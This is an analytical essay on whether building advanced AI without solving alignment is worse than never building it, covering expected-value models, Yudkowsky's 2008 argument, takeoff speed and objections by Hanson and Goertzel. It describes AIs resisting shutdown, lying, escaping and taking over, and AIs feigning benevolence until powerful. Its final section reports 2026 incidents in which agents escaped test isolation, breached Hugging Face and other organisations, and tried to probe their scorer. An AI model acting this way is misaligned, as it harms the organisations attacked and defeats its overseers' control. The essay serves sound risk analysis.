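# Is building advanced AI without alignment worse than not building it at all?

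## The four outcomes and the claim that one is the worst

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to try to do what the people in charge of it want. Whether what they want is good is a separate question. An AI is unaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Today's systems already raise the problem, but the larger worry is advanced AI, which matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and especially superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Whether people will build advanced AI and whether they will solve alignment are both open questions.

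That allows four outcomes. According to a common argument about AI risk, the worst is advanced AI without alignment, worse even than double failure, where humanity achieves neither. This claim, called the asymmetry here, sounds odd because it implies that one success out of two is worse than none.

| | Alignment solved | Alignment not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI built | Very capable AI works for people, on disease, poverty and science | AI with goals nobody intended holds the power; people have lost control or are dead |
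| Advanced AI not built | Life goes on much as now, with an unused method for aligning AI | Double failure: life goes on much as now |

The top-left cell is what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "victory", an outcome with both Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits means getting access to the main good things superintelligence could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines regrown neurons for people with Alzheimer's disease, therapies that restore the old to youthful health, and good advice on avoiding wars. Because Benefits requires only access, a totalitarian regime that controlled a superintelligence and used it badly would still satisfy Carlsmith's definition.

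In the top-right cell, AIs resist shutdown, lie about what they can do, escape from the computers that hold them and gather resources, on a scale that people can no longer correct. Carlsmith stresses that this could happen without a single AI planning it. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and together end up with all the power, even while they keep fighting and trading with each other.

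Double failure would leave the world roughly as it is now. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. There is also widespread suffering and some continuing risk to the species.

The bottom-left cell is worth about the same, because an alignment method can't help cure diseases or bring other benefits until someone builds AI and uses the method. This outcome may also be hard to reach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports its opponents' view that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier, which gives researchers more powerful systems to study. If they are right, a world that stopped building AI would learn little more about aligning it.

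### Never, not yet, abandoned

"Not built" can describe very different histories, and the value of the bottom row depends on which one is meant.

Not building advanced AI may mean never building it. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that humanity without advanced AI might last a long time but would stay exposed to asteroids and ecological disasters, and would miss the flourishing that makes up most of the future's potential value. The essay treats that loss as comparable in scale to extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a related result from background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than advanced AI. If that chance never falls below some fixed level, humanity eventually dies out, and any gamble with some chance of success is better than never building. That is a strong assumption, since a civilisation could also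 lower its background risk without advanced AI.

Not building advanced AI often means not building it yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that might last decades, and the word "premature" in its title suggests a delay rather than a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

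People may also abandon the project partway, because it proves too hard or because governments stop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium and finds that it can serve a state's own interest once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of winning. Critics answer that each state would still have reason to defect. An abandoned project can also restart. Carlsmith points out in his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, that a world which avoids the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents forever or build them at some point and accept the risk.

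### The argument in premises

The usual case for the asymmetry has four premises.

1. The ability to build advanced AI can arrive before the knowledge of how to align it.
2. If people then build unaligned AI, they cannot undo the resulting loss.
3. The future they lose was worth a great deal.
4. What the AI does instead is worth little, or less than nothing.

It follows, supposedly, that building advanced AI without alignment is worse than not building it, even if nobody ever solves alignment.

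*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports the first premise by arguing that a beneficial superintelligence requires people to solve two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while a harmful one requires only the first. In a race, a team that skips alignment has less to do and may well finish first. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the more careful claim that aligned systems may be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. This gap would matter most in a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within days to months. *The Problem* argues that this transition would probably be quick.

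*From AGI to ASI* (2026), however, suggests that alignment difficulties may slow capability progress, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research or deployment. This probably narrows the gap but does not close it, because developers would not be slowed by a system that only appears controllable, which is the kind Carlsmith has in mind.

The second premise distinguishes a mistake from a delay. People can lift a ban, but once rogue AIs are the dominant actors on the planet, nobody is left who can reverse the decision to build them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues that researchers should prefer wrongly rejecting a working alignment scheme to wrongly accepting a broken one, because the first error causes a comparatively small loss by postponing safe AI, while the second causes an astronomically large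 one. But the paper assumes that people will eventually build advanced AI, so the small loss is only the loss from waiting. It does not compare unaligned AI with a future in which advanced AI is never built.

That exposes a weakness in the third premise. If most of the value of the future depends on aligned superintelligence, then a takeover (unaligned AI gaining decisive power over humanity) and a permanent failure to build both destroy that value, and the size of the loss gives no reason to rank one below the other. The premise supports the asymmetry only if a future without advanced AI is itself worth a lot, or if "not built" means "not yet". Otherwise the asymmetry rests entirely on the fourth premise.

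### The arithmetic

Let aligned advanced AI be worth 1, no advanced AI be worth *b*, and unaligned AI be worth *m*. Zero stands for a future with nothing of value, such as an empty planet, so *m* can be negative. Assume *b* and *m* are both below 1. The asymmetry is the claim that *m* is less than *b*.

If people build advanced AI and the chance that it is aligned is *p*, the expected value is *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*. Building beats not building when this exceeds *b*:

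*p* + (1 − *p*)*m* > *b*

*p*(1 − *m*) > *b* − *m*

*p* > (*b* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

The right-hand side of the last line is the break-even probability, the chance of alignment above which building has a higher expected value than not building. With *b* = 0.3 and an unaligned future worth nothing (*m* = 0), it is 0.3/1, or 30%. If the unaligned future is as bad as the aligned one is good (*m* = −1), it rises to 1.3/2, or 65%. If the unaligned future has modest value (*m* = 0.2), it falls to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The table adds two other values of *b*, one for a reader who thinks a future without advanced AI is nearly worthless and one for a reader who thinks it is nearly as good as the best outcome.

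| Value of no advanced AI | *m* = −1 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.02 | 51% | 2% | build at any odds |
| *b* = 0.3 | 65% | 30% | 12.5% |
| *b* = 0.9 | 95% | 90% | 87.5% |

The entry "build at any odds" appears because *m* there is larger than *b*. Whenever *m* is at least *b*, even a failed attempt at alignment leaves the world no worse than not building, and any chance of success is a gain. So within this model, someone who rejects the asymmetry has no reason not to build. Accepting it establishes only that the break-even probability is above zero, which isn't enough to show that nobody should build.

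How far above zero depends heavily on what goes into *b*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* holds that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. If extinction is *m* = 0, a 90% chance of alignment is insufficient only if *b* exceeds 0.9. That seems implausibly high if the alternative is never building, but much more plausible if the alternative is a delay. If humanity waits 30 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year, its chance of surviving the wait is about 97%. If it then builds with a 95% chance of alignment, *b* is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92.

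Economic models can produce even more demanding thresholds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) computes the probability of misalignment at which a benevolent planner would be indifferent between having transformative AI and not having it. Under one setting of its parameters, that probability is about 0.0028%, which means alignment would have to be about 99.997% likely for the planner to break even. The figure depends on assumptions about growth and the value of extra consumption, so it should not be read as an estimate of the risk humanity ought to accept.

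The same symbols show when different kinds of work pay. Let *q* be the chance that people build advanced AI at all. The expected value of the future is

*q*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*] + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Raising *p* by a small amount adds *q*(1 − *m*) times that amount to the expected value. If *q* is zero, alignment work adds nothing, because it helps only if someone builds advanced AI. If someone does, it helps more the worse the unaligned outcome is. Raising *q*, as capability work does, adds *p* + (1 − *p*)*m* − *b* per unit, which is positive only when *p* is above the break-even probability. Below it, making advanced AI more likely lowers the expected value of the future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes the similar point that the chance of an attempt to build superintelligence producing nothing does not change whether the attempt is worth making, provided that little is lost when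 this happens.

If *b* = 0.3, *m* = 0, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the future is worth 0.25. An alignment project that raises *p* to 0.3 increases that value to 0.30, while a capability project that raises *q* to 0.6 reduces it to 0.24.

Few real projects change only one of these numbers. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In the example, a project that raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.22 but also raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the total to 0.244, so it does harm even though it makes the AI a little safer. If alignment research does depend on frontier systems, capability work raises *p* as well as *q*, which counts in its favour. The formula doesn't show how large these side effects are, so people who agree on *b* and *m* can still disagree about what to work on.

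### Whose interests count

Both *b* and *m* depend on whose interests the evaluation includes, and Bostrom distinguishes two perspectives. The person-affecting view includes only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also includes the interests of people who may or may not come to exist, including all possible future generations.

On the impersonal view, a hundred-year halt followed by a successful launch loses little value, as long as humanity survives the wait, because nearly all the people who will ever live come afterwards and enjoy the result. So *b* is close to 1. On the person-affecting view, almost everyone who counts has died before the benefits arrive, so *b* reflects only the value of their ordinary lives. If aligned AI could have ended ageing, that may be a small fraction of what they might have had. The same policy therefore has a high break-even probability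 on the impersonal view and possibly a very low one on the person-affecting view.

The value of *m* also differs between the two views. An AI that kills everyone deprives each existing person of some decades of life, and on the impersonal view the loss also includes every later generation. If the AI went on to create minds with good lives, those lives could raise *m* on the impersonal view but would add nothing on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view is therefore not always the more cautious one. Someone who holds it and also agrees that humanity without advanced AI forfeits most of its potential will assign "never" a *b* near zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether *m* is zero or negative.

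### What four cells leave out

A single number for each outcome hides a lot of variation within it. The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* ranks twelve broad classes of future from best to worst, looking 100 to 200 years ahead or more. It uses ASI to mean artificial superintelligence. The classes and their ranks are listed below, grouped roughly under the headings used above.

| Outcome | Endgames, with rank |
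|---|---|
| Built and aligned | Flourishing under values that society sets, with care for animals and AIs (1); ASI in many hands (2); aligned, but for the benefit of humans alone (4); aligned to its creators (5) |
| Not built | No ASI (3) |
| Built and unaligned | No takeover (6); takeover with good effects for people (7); tyranny (8); everyone dies (10); survivors who would rather be dead (11); AI that maximises human suffering (12) |
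| Could occur with or without advanced AI | Major catastrophe that sets civilisation back more than a century (9) |

The author ranks the endgames by personal preference, from a largely utilitarian standpoint, and is least sure where to place misaligned AI that does not take over. The ranking agrees with the asymmetry in placing every unaligned endgame below "No ASI", but it also places two aligned endgames there, the fourth and fifth. In the fourth, factory farms may persist, and in the fifth, life depends on the values of whichever company or government built the AI.

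*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) develops the second worry into a dilemma in which misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while aligned AI gives people a tool for catastrophic misuse. Both points affect the 1 in the formula, which is the value of an aligned future. If the average aligned future is worth only *a* on the same scale, the break-even probability becomes (*b* − *m*)/(*a* − *m*). With *b* = 0.3, *m* = 0 and *a* = 0.6, it rises from 30% to 50%. If *a* is no greater than *b* and *m* is below *b*, building is not the better choice at any probability of alignment.

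The unaligned outcomes vary even more. The twelfth endgame requires a flipped sign in an otherwise fully aligned system. This is an extreme case of a near miss, in which an AI is given almost the right values but an error makes the result worse than indifference. The author calls this endgame extremely unlikely. But *m* is an average over everything unaligned AI might do, so rare outcomes can dominate it. Suppose unaligned AI has a 90% chance of leaving an empty world (worth 0), a 9% chance of leaving a tolerable one (worth 0.2), and a 1% chance of leaving one so bad that it is worth −50. Then *m* is about −0.48, and with *b* = 0.3 the break-even probability is 53%, compared with 30% if unaligned AI always caused extinction.

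## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument and the speed of capability gain

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2007) chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is an early and blunt statement of the view that building AI without alignment is worse than not building it. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose makers know how to give it benevolent motivations and have done so. He considers it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but writes, "What is not acceptable is succeeding at AI and failing at Friendly AI."

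Yudkowsky makes the remark in a passage on computer hardware and doesn't defend it there. His reasons are scattered through the rest of the chapter. He treats a failure to build AI as temporary, because he finds it implausible that humanity could go on for thousands or millions of years without any mind ever exceeding today's limits on intelligence. Failing at both building AI and aligning it therefore leaves people another chance to solve the problem.

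### Power and motive

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them picture the gap between a dull person and Einstein, when the gap that matters is the one between humans and other animals. Even the power of guns and money depends on intelligence, since people had to invent guns and mice have no use for money. Humans came to dominate the planet despite their poor claws and teeth. A mind as far above humans as humans are above mice might come to dominate humans in a similar way.

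So far this favours neither side, since an AI that could wipe out humanity could presumably also cure diseases. Yudkowsky calls it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake to assume that an AI will do something because it could. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. He finds the same mistake in "AI could destroy us, so we should not build it" and in "AI could save millions of lives, so we should", because both leave out what the AI is trying to achieve.

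He also thinks that nobody can fill the gap with a prediction about AIs in general, because the space of possible minds is enormous and humanity occupies a tiny dot in it. The builders' task is to pick one design that they have reason to expect will have good effects. If they pick badly, the AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that people need scarce resources to survive and that an AI may use those resources for its own goals, for instance by harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

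Few people would press a button that they knew would destroy the world. Yudkowsky argues that disaster is more likely to come from someone who presses it while mistaken about what it does. In his view, builders who don't know how to make an AI friendly are not dangerous as long as they realize this.

### Technical and philosophical failure

One of the two kinds of failure Yudkowsky describes is technical failure, in which the code does not do what its programmers think it does. His example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence built this way might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

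Tests might not reveal the problem. While the AI is weak, it can only produce smiles by doing things that make people smile, so it behaves as its makers hoped. The failure appears once it has other ways to satisfy the same criterion. Yudkowsky compares this to a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted 100 photographs it had never seen, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

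In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act in ways that earn rewards, is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The correction is fair, and Hibbard had already replaced his 2001 proposal by 2004. But the worry about smiles doesn't seem to depend on the algorithm. It arises whenever builders use something measurable in place of what they care about and then give the system much more power than it had during testing.

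In a philosophical failure, the builders get what they asked for and it helps nobody. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who instruct an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system they admire. The first communists sincerely expected communism to make workers' lives easier and richer. An AI that pursued communism as an end in itself would have no reason to reconsider if this didn't happen, but an AI that aimed to improve workers' lives could notice that the plan wasn't working and drop it. Similarly, an AI built by people who thought that the Sun circles the Earth could work out the truth.

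Only technical failure is misalignment in the sense used here. An AI that faithfully imposes its makers' bad idea is aligned, so it belongs in the top-left cell of the table of four outcomes. Yudkowsky still counts it as a failure of Friendly AI, so more outcomes count as bad under his ranking than under the asymmetry. His ranking resembles the forum ranking described earlier, which placed some aligned futures below a future with no superintelligence.

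### Why the dangerous half might come first

The argument so far shows that unfriendly AI would be bad. The problem becomes urgent if people can build powerful AI before they know how to make it friendly, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect that they can.

One factor in Yudkowsky's argument is hardware. The more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to produce it. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human minds through vast trial and error, without any understanding. Yudkowsky jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He sees no reason why faster computers would also make an AI friendlier.

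His other reason is the state of research. In 2006 he could find almost no technical literature on friendliness, and he did not think that engineers could add it to a finished design at the last minute. He also doubted that the field's existing methods suited the purpose. Users could not tell how neural networks reached their decisions. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, could produce code that usually did what its users wanted but also did something else. He most feared that the field would develop mature, powerful techniques that nobody could use for Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work.

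Yudkowsky's worry about neural networks still looks relevant, because the leading AI systems are now based on them. His complaint about the missing literature is less relevant now that alignment is a research field. His hardware argument also seems too one-sided. Alignment researchers can use powerful computers too, and if they learn most from studying powerful systems, as some opponents of a slowdown believe, extra computing power gives them more powerful systems to study. But it may still help capability more than alignment, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only that.

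### The chain reaction

Whether builders can correct a mistake depends partly on how fast the AI improves, which Yudkowsky illustrates with an example from nuclear physics. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court in Chicago. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and at 1 it sustains itself. The team added layers slowly, but once the reaction started, it ran at the speed of the neutrons, much faster than the team had built the pile.

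An AI that can improve its own design might behave in the same way. Each improvement could make it better at finding the next, and Yudkowsky stresses the huge difference between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. Nobody could then use the slow progress of human researchers to predict how fast the AI will improve once that average passes one.

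In a toy model of the analogy, one improvement leads to *k* others of the same size, each of which leads to *k* more, and so on. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1.

| Further improvements per improvement (*k*) | Total, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 |
| 1.0006 | no limit |

The last two rows support Yudkowsky's argument, because a tiny change in *k* removes the limit. But the table doesn't show how long a round takes. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,156 rounds to double. That is 19 minutes if a round lasts one second, but 96 years if it lasts a month, as it might if people still have to run experiments and build hardware. Self-improvement can therefore sustain itself and still be slow. A fast takeoff requires a *k* well above 1, very short rounds,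 or both.

Yudkowsky expects the rounds to be short. He argues that physics would allow a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one and so experiences a subjective year every 31 seconds. He also describes a scenario, which he presents only as imagined, in which such a mind might obtain molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in about a week. A delay at any step, such as in a laboratory that the AI needs people to run, would make this take longer.

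The table also assumes that *k* stays fixed. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge in their 2010 paper that an AI would face diminishing returns, since it would make the easiest improvements first. They still expect rapid progress. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program as soon as someone writes it. They also suspect that humans are nowhere near the limit of intelligence, since the first species able to build a technological civilisation may well be the dumbest that could. Both are reasons to take a high *k* seriously, but neither gives a value for it.

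A September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham finds that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the toy model, this corresponds roughly to a *k* below 1. The finding is more reassuring if *k* rises gradually, because people should then get some warning. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 already multiplies the total gain from each improvement by five. But if one new method raises *k* from 0.5 to 1.5, people get no warning.

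Yudkowsky argues that because an AI's capability might jump sharply, builders can't assume they will be able to monitor it against its will, rewrite it, threaten it with force or keep control of a button that rewards it. They need an AI that doesn't want to hurt people. He thinks sharp jumps are likely, but he also assumes them as an engineering precaution. That precaution can be reasonable even if a jump is unlikely, just as a bridge designer can reasonably plan for a load that will probably never come. But someone who claims that building AI now would probably end in disaster needs evidence that a jump is probable, or that disaster would come by some other route.

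### Who has to cooperate

The speed of a takeoff also affects how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky sorts proposals for reducing risk into three kinds. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses to cooperate, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a local strategy needs only one group with enough skill and money. He thinks local strategies are usually the most practical, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

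Majoritarian strategies work if no single defector can do catastrophic damage. Governments might then require researchers to report how they plan to make their AIs friendly and punish those whose AIs cause harm. Some researchers would still get it wrong, but the friendly majority of AIs could contain the results. If any one unfriendly AI could destroy the world, a friendly majority wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky compares that situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually. Building AIs that choose to stop improving at a safe level wouldn't help either, unless they could defeat AIs that don't stop or prevent people from building such AIs.

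In a fast takeoff, one team's success can be enough. If the first AI to cross the threshold quickly becomes more powerful than everything else, its goals mostly determine what happens next. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect and gives humans as an example. They were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees by evolutionary standards, but they ended up with all the technology. The team would have to get Friendly AI right only once, but it would have to do so on its first try and before anyone else finished a sloppier AI.

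Yudkowsky recommends preparing for a rapid jump in AI capability. If the jump never comes, the technical work is still useful, and people can switch to making sure that most AIs are friendly. A plan that relies on slow growth has no such fallback if growth is fast.

This reasoning led him away from a ban. He thought that halting a technology would normally require unanimity, and he doubted that governments could control computing hardware when it was already in people's watches and dishwashers. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise thought that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it offers would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Yudkowsky now calls for a global ban, as the previous section described. The asymmetry is compatible with both positions. It favours whichever of research or prohibition is more likely to work, but it doesn't show which one that is.

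### Hanson's objection: the gains would spread

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counts only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history with a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

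Hanson then describes Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. These tools were decades ahead of their time, but they did not enable the team to take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AIs could do without that community if Engelbart's team could not.

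Hanson expects a leader's advantage to shrink when rivals can copy its work, when everyone shares standards and when firms depend on one another for supplies. He expects it to grow when early wins make later wins easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor, while farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily in those later cases.

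Yudkowsky accepts the list but adds "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output can be used to improve the competitor further. He thinks recursivity and the accumulation of advantages explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could also keep others from using them, while it is harder to keep others from using a good idea. Hanson replies that he isn't sure what recursivity means and doesn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

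One weakness of the Engelbart example is that people did the thinking in every round. Better tools didn't give his team better brains or more of them, whereas an AI that could do research would improve the researcher itself. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because an AI might also have to discover thousands of details by trial and error. The dispute is then about how many of them it could find alone, by running copies of itself, before rivals caught up or copied the results.

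### Goertzel's objection: possible is not likely

Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called OpenCog, objected from closer to home. He had held the title of Director of Research at Yudkowsky's institute and still advised it. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complains that he has never seen a clear argument for the view that advanced AI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race. He therefore assembles one himself from four premises that he has often heard:

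1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard, or fast, takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce something that does not respect people's right to exist.

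Goertzel finds the first premise plausible, though he wonders whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He rejects the second because human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. This reply isn't very strong, because past changes happened among humans, who share most of their psychology, and Yudkowsky and colleagues agree that values should keep changing. They worry that most random changes would be for the worse.

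The two sides are closer on the third premise than they sound. Goertzel thinks a hard takeoff is possible but can't put odds on it. He considers it very unlikely before some AI has plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expects the approach to that level to be fairly gradual. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since Fermi's team also approached the threshold gradually. They disagree instead about whether people can learn enough from experiments below the threshold about what happens above it.

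Goertzel thinks they do. On the fourth premise he has no firm view, and he expects researchers to identify the features that make an AI safe by studying early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

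Fermi's pile partly supports both sides. His measurements below the threshold let him predict that it lay between the 56th and 57th layers. But he had a theory that connected the pile's behavior below the threshold to its behavior above it, and neutrons don't act differently when they are being tested. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to. Experiments on artificial toddlers would be a poor guide to such an AI.

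Goertzel's plan includes the option of a pause, but he writes in the same post that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, people would take the next step even if the experiments showed that it was too dangerous.

He also doubts that anyone can prove a practical AI safe. "Safety" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal, and he suspects that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power will be somewhat unpredictable. This doubt helps his case only if unproven AI is usually safe. If the Scary Idea were true and proof were impossible, nobody should build advanced AI.

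The rest of his objection is still important. He accepts that AI could wipe out humanity, but showing that this is possible doesn't show that it is likely. He worries more about malicious people using early AI for destruction. He also thinks that people may need AI's help to manage the other technologies now under development, and that AI could cure diseases that kill people every day. In the terms of the previous section, he estimates a higher chance of success and a lower value for not building. He can still agree that a completed takeover would be worse than either kind of delay.

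Hanson's reply to this post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, takes a different position from both men. He doubts that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, but he thinks it quite likely that the whole world economy will suddenly start to grow much faster, with machines doing most of the thinking. He also considers it inevitable that uncontrolled competition will produce creatures whose values differ from ours. In that sense he expects a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI, but he doesn't want anyone to try to prevent it soon. He thinks attempting a world government would be riskier, and he finds it tolerable, if not ideal, for our descendants to depart from our values as we have departed from our ancestors'.

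### What the ranking needs from speed

Hanson's position shows that "fast or slow?" combines the question of how quickly capability grows with the question of whether one project or the whole economy gets the gains. People can leave the first question open and still agree on much else. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel start from a list of points on which they seem to agree, including that AGI is likely this century and will bring sweeping change "after a slow or hard takeoff".

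The asymmetry itself depends very little on speed. If a takeover kills everyone, the future afterwards is the same whether it took a week or thirty years. A slower takeover gives people some extra decades of life, which matters on the person-affecting view.

Speed matters a great deal for whether to build. In a slow takeoff, researchers have more time to find an alignment method, and people have more chances to notice a bad system and shut it down. Suppose that a future without advanced AI is worth 0.3, an aligned one 1 and a takeover 0. In a fast takeoff, let the chance of alignment be 20%, with no chance of correcting a failure. Building is then worth 0.2, less than the 0.3 from leaving it alone. Now let a slow takeoff raise the chance of alignment to 30%, and let people catch half of the failures and return to a world without advanced AI. Building is worth

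0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.405.

The better choice has changed, but a takeover is still worth 0. Slow AI development would therefore be a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but not to stop ranking it as the worst outcome.

People can also overstate how much safer a slow takeoff would be. Extra years do little if governments and companies don't use them, or if an unsafe AI behaves well for as long as people can still correct it. And if slow progress lets many developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, more of them have to get alignment right. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. A single failure would be disastrous if the nine aligned systems couldn't contain the tenth. In that case, a single leading project with the same 90% chance would be safer, although it would concentrate an alarming amount of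 power.

Speed could still affect the value of a takeover by changing what kind of takeover it is. A machine that abruptly rearranges the planet around one fixed goal may leave a very different future from an economy of competing AIs whose values drift over generations. Hanson would presumably prefer the second future, since he can tolerate the drift. But his tolerance comes from his view of changing values, and someone who thinks the resulting future is worthless would think so no matter how long it took to arrive.

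## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and whether failure can be undone

The case for the asymmetry assumes that once people lose control to unaligned AI, they cannot get it back. Nobody can safely test this on a superintelligence. But in 2026, several AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of real organisations without anyone telling them to. As far as the public record shows, people regained control each time. These failures were much smaller than the one the argument is about, but they show what recovery depends on.

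### From the July attack to the autumn pauses

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research.

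The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI dates its own alarm to 19 July in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its involvement public the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

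The agents had a narrow aim. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers as well as the answers themselves. OpenAI's July disclosure (2026) described them as hunting for the answers, but METR found that they could already work these out. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

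OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic had this problem as well as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

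In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

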